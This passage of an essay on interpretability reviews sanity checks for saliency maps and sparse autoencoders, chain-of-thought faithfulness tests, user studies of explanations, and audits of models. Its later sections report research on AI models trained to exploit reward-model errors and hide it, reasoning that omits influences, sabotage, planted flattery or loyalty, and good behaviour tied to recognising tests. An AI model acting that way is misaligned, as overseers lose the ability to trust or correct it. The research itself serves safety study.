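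Their evidence is mostly example maps that they judged by eye. This is much safer than usual because they built the tasks and knew which object a correct map should highlight. They did not address the label test, but a similar objection seems to apply, since a network that memorizes shuffled labels for digits still has to use the digits.

Both sides can be right about the bone X-rays. Guided Backprop gives a doctor no evidence that the network has learned something about bones, because an untrained network produces the same map. An engineer who suspects that the network is reading a label printed in the corner can better test this by training one network that relies on the label and another that doesn't, then checking whether their maps differ. Yona and Greenfeld accept that failing a randomization test can rule out a method for a particular purpose, but passing proves very little. A program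 that used the weights to generate random static would pass both tests without explaining anything.

The results of these tests can also depend on the model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that locate objects in photographs. They used a visual checklist and 15 detections to score how much the maps changed under random weights. Guided Backprop scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 on an older one, Faster R-CNN. Guided Backprop modifies the gradient only at a common type of unit called a ReLU, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that detector the method just computes the plain gradient. Shen wanted to see these checks "applied more frequently", and this result is a good reason to repeat them on each new model instead of relying on earlier results.

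### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The same kind of test has since caused trouble for sparse autoencoders, which circuits researchers use to separate the several meanings a neuron can have. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set:

x ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m

The vector x is the model's activity at some point in a text. Each d_j is a direction that stands for one feature, and z_j is how active the feature is. Almost all the z_j are zero. The autoencoder's encoder computes the z_j, and its decoder holds the directions.

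An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model describe each one from passages that activate it. A language model then uses the description to guess which other passages activate the feature. A high score for these guesses means that the description fits, but researchers have often also taken it to mean that the feature is something the model being studied learned.

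Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance, so the scoring itself was not broken. Scores for trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on single-layer models.

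The features differed, however, in the range of words they responded to. In the random models, a typical feature responded to one word or a handful of words, at every depth. In the trained models, features deeper in the network responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that fires only on the word "Tuesday" is very easy to describe accurately, but the description doesn't show what training did. Yona and Greenfeld's point about digits is similar, in that a random network still passes on a lot of the structure of its input.

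Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in this data. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though the type of autoencoder matters.

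They then moved to real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. In their "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction starts out random and has to stay near its starting point during training. It did almost as well as a normal autoencoder:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fit of the written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
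| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen autoencoder can still learn quite a lot. Korznikov and colleagues count a direction as "near" its starting direction if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The encoder is also free to learn.

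With completely frozen directions, the reconstruction score dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so those two measures detect some learning. Concept detection hardly got worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by luck. They present their results as a criticism of the measures and not of sparse autoencoders in general, which seems right. A new autoencoder that clearly beat all these baselines would have better evidence behind it than most do now.

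### Plausible and faithful text

Written explanations are even easier to believe than pictures. Shen warned that simple ways of training a model to explain itself would probably optimize for "how credible the explanation sounds to a human" rather than how accurately it describes the model's internal steps. Researchers now call these qualities plausibility and faithfulness, and an explanation can have either without the other.

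The warning has become more pressing with reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. This reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights to see whether it is. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours option B, or that someone has obtained the answer key without permission. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Like the randomization tests, this method changes something that affects the output and checks whether the explanation reflects the change.

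Written hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, but in only 53.9% when it came from the professor and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before.

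These percentages depend heavily on the grader. Young's main grader was a language model that decided whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the main grader. Presumably many models mention the professor and then argue for option B as if they had reached it independently. Whether that counts as faithful is partly a matter of definition, so the ranking of hints and models is less certain than the decimal places imply. Under either grader, a sizeable share of the reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer.

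Planted hints are also rather artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions without hints, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both. It used the hemispheres to settle one question, then argued in the other that "south" means little between continents. By a strict criterion, the worst model contradicted itself on 13% of pairs, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 0.37%. The low rate is encouraging, but this method catches unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to contradictory answers.

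Shen worried about what training rewards, and a better reward may be possible. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's reasoning when a second model can use it to predict how the first would answer an altered question. The model earns nothing for reasoning that only sounds good, or for saying a hint influenced it when the hint had no effect. This training raised a monitor's score at detecting the influence of hints by 35 points. The gain was only 2 points on more general altered questions, and the improvement did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer. So far the method seems to teach models to disclose particular kinds of influence more than to explain their answers in general.

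### Many tests and few shared questions

Shen had asked for better ways to evaluate explanations. When he and Hase reviewed the field in 2021, they found many evaluation methods. Rohin Shah, summarizing the review in the Alignment Newsletter, described the problem as too many standards. Hase and Shen suspected that researchers were proposing methods and tests without being clear about what question they wanted to answer.

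Hase and Shen's main example is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Suppose an attribution map of a chest scan highlights the label printed in the corner. This could mean that this particular network relies on the label, that networks trained this way usually come to rely on it, or that the label helps predict pneumonia in this hospital's data. Each claim needs a different test, and randomizing one network's weights mainly tests the first. Hase and Shen found that researchers rarely specified which claim they were making, which made it hard to find direct comparisons of more than a couple of methods on the same question.

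They also noticed that many papers graded explanations by how well they matched human-written ones. This measures plausibility, and it can reward a method for producing deceptive explanations. The same comparison can show whether a model reasons as people do, but only if the explanations are faithful.

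## Testing whether an explanation helps its user

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being useful to the person reading it. In *Interpretability in ML*, Shen says it remains to be seen whether explanations help in practice, and that for the techniques of the time the answer is "uncertain and possibly even negative". The three studies he cites of people using explanations support "uncertain" well, but the support for "negative" is weaker and comes mostly from one result in one study.

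### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights (the "clear" versions), and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical across versions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

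In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the guess and e the final estimate, the two main measures are:

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − e|

A low simulation error means the person can predict the model's output. A low deviation means the person follows that output, which is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong.

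People with the clear two-feature model had much lower simulation errors than the others, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistic. But they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where their own estimates were less accurate than the model's.

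To test whether people could correct a model's mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed them a final apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom and doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

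This is the result behind "possibly even negative", and Shen reports it correctly by quoting the paper. But his quotation stops one sentence too early, just before Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that they had found a way to reduce the harm. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the price when they didn't see the message, but made no significant difference when they did. The harm was also absent from the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Shen mentions neither this nor the large improvement in simulation.

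People who could predict the model better were worse at catching its mistake, perhaps because someone who knows the formula can work out that three bathrooms add more than a million dollars without asking whether anybody would pay that. People with the black box seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would account for the strange layout. Their guesses of its prediction were too low, which may have pulled their final estimates towards a sensible price. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers also distracted people from the apartment itself.

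### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

In Shen's second source, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They built the exercise around six common problems. To create one of these, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values might do. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. Six participants worked with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separately learned curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP to explain a black-box model.

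The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw scrambled charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what the score axis meant.

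Shen reports that data scientists may misread such charts, trust the model too much and explain away suspicious results. That is a fair summary, but it omits that the choice of tool mattered. People using the GAM read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. The study is good evidence of misuse, but weak evidence that the tools do harm, because it had no group working without one. We can't tell from it whether the data scientists would have found more or fewer problems from the data alone.

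### Five methods, 32 students

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted income from census records.

In the forward simulation test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

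Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives rules that nearly guarantee the model's answer, and Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that would change that answer. Prototype is a model that classifies an input by its resemblance to a known example and shows that example. Composite combines all four. The table gives some of the results.

| Method and test | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
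|---|---|---|
| LIME, census records | +11.3 | 2.4 to 20.1 |
| LIME, film reviews | +1.0 | −8.6 to 10.6 |
| Prototype, counterfactual test | +9.5 | 1.0 to 18.1 |
| Prototype, forward test | −2.6 | −12.2 to 7.0 |
| Composite, counterfactual test | +7.4 | −2.0 to 16.7 |

Of the twenty comparisons, only those in the first and third rows show statistically significant gains, and chance alone would produce about one. But Hase and Bansal had only about four student tests for each pairing of method and dataset, and their intervals are so wide that most of the methods could have a useful benefit the study missed.

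Shen says that Hase and Bansal found "very few benefits", which is true, but he doesn't mention that LIME and Prototype each helped in one setting. He also says that the explanations students rated more highly were not very useful in improving their performance. This isn't quite right, because LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets and was the method that helped with census records. Hase and Bansal found that a student's rating of an explanation didn't predict whether the student would answer correctly. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

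### When the heatmap is wrong

None of the three studies tested explanations at several levels of accuracy, though Kaur and colleagues compared normal charts with scrambled ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a preregistered experiment with 200 people. Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, based on whether one short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. A heatmap showed where to look. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so the right stretch was hard to find without the heatmap. For three of the four groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap sideways so that only part of it covered the right stretch. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

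| Correctness of heatmap | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with a fully correct heatmap, the loss was 0.76 standard deviations at 70% correctness and 0.87 at 55%. Faithfulness therefore matters to users, and the tests in the previous section are worth running. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, because the study had only about 50 people in each group. A gap of this size in correctness is important to test because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about that much.

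Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly say what the AI was detecting. The task is artificial, and the study had no group without a heatmap, but it does show that an explanation can be entirely correct and still fail to help about half its users.

At 55% correctness, where people barely did better than chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Similarly, in the apartment study's first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, but followed them no more closely. People rate an explanation by whether it seems complete and sensible, and they usually can't tell what is missing. Ratings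 therefore can't replace tests of whether people can predict the model's output, follow it at the right times or catch its errors.

### Experts looking for a planted flaw

Shen replied in the comments that safety work needs explanations only for trained technical people. The survey of data scientists gives this some support, since those with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But one participant with four years' experience saw no red flags in the scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

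*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer test, in which Anthropic gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model exploited the other five too, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. Anthropic also trained it not to admit any of this.

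| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

The 1.5 hours in the first row is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because it is the best result from a larger group. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organizers split after one researcher solved the puzzle before most of the others were awake. This researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which autoencoder features became active, and found one for errors in reward models. Team 3 beat the rest of the original group without the autoencoder. Marks and colleagues write that a simple search of the training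 data by meaning could have replaced the autoencoder in team 1's solution, although they found other uses of autoencoders that did better than such a search. Access to the training data made the most obvious difference, since all three teams that had it succeeded, but there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this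 to 58.0% without examining the model's internals.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and trying to push the models' internal activity towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent failed to make use of good evidence from some tools, because it used the tool too rarely, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't turn what it saw into a hypothesis. The data scientists had much the same trouble with their charts.

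*AuditBench* doesn't refute Shen, because a human specialist might do better than this agent and planted flaws may not resemble ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones. Still, expert users aren't enough to support Shen's reply. Experts are less likely to misread a tool, but the tool must also find things they would otherwise miss, and the evidence that tools do this is still modest.

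### Who pays for a look inside?

Shen ends by noting that every approach he covered increased training or processing time, reduced accuracy, or both, while black-box models had the best results in many areas. A developer worried about rivals therefore has little reason to do more than "token compliance". In The Gradient, Shen calls this troubling. As a partial answer, he suggests further research, public commitments, and outreach about the risks of doing without interpretability. He cites the Partnership on AI and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as steps in the right direction.

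Shen's pessimistic argument doesn't separate building a readable model from inspecting a finished one, and it fits the first much better. Making a model readable may put its developer at a disadvantage with every answer the model gives, as with the sparse transformers described earlier. Inspecting a finished model takes researchers' time and some computing power, but customers get the same model at the same speed. A rival who skips the inspection gains a head start of perhaps days or weeks, and may miss a fault that a careful developer would have wanted to fix anyway.

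Public commitments might offset a developer's losses from a short delay, but their value depends on how well the tools work. A developer could keep a promise to "use interpretability" by running a sparse autoencoder that finds nothing, which would again be token compliance. A promise to catch a stated share of planted flaws would be harder to keep with little effort.

At least one developer has examined a model's internals before releasing it. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes internal features that respond to fake or suspicious-looking situations and grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour thus seems to have depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone. This is only one case, from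 a company unusually interested in interpretability, but it shows that competition doesn't rule out examining a model's internals before release.

Interpretability methods also need to be compared with easier ways of checking a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the behaviour of five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage the company's work. Using the agent's reports and transcripts, a researcher correctly identified which models were saboteurs within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post that discusses the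 audit of Claude Opus 4, warns that people may not be able to keep up with this work as more models need auditing.

Reading transcripts was enough for saboteur models like these. But Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained these models to hide, and they list models that conceal their aims or recognize an audit as cases still to test. A developer would have the most reason to inspect the internals of models like those.
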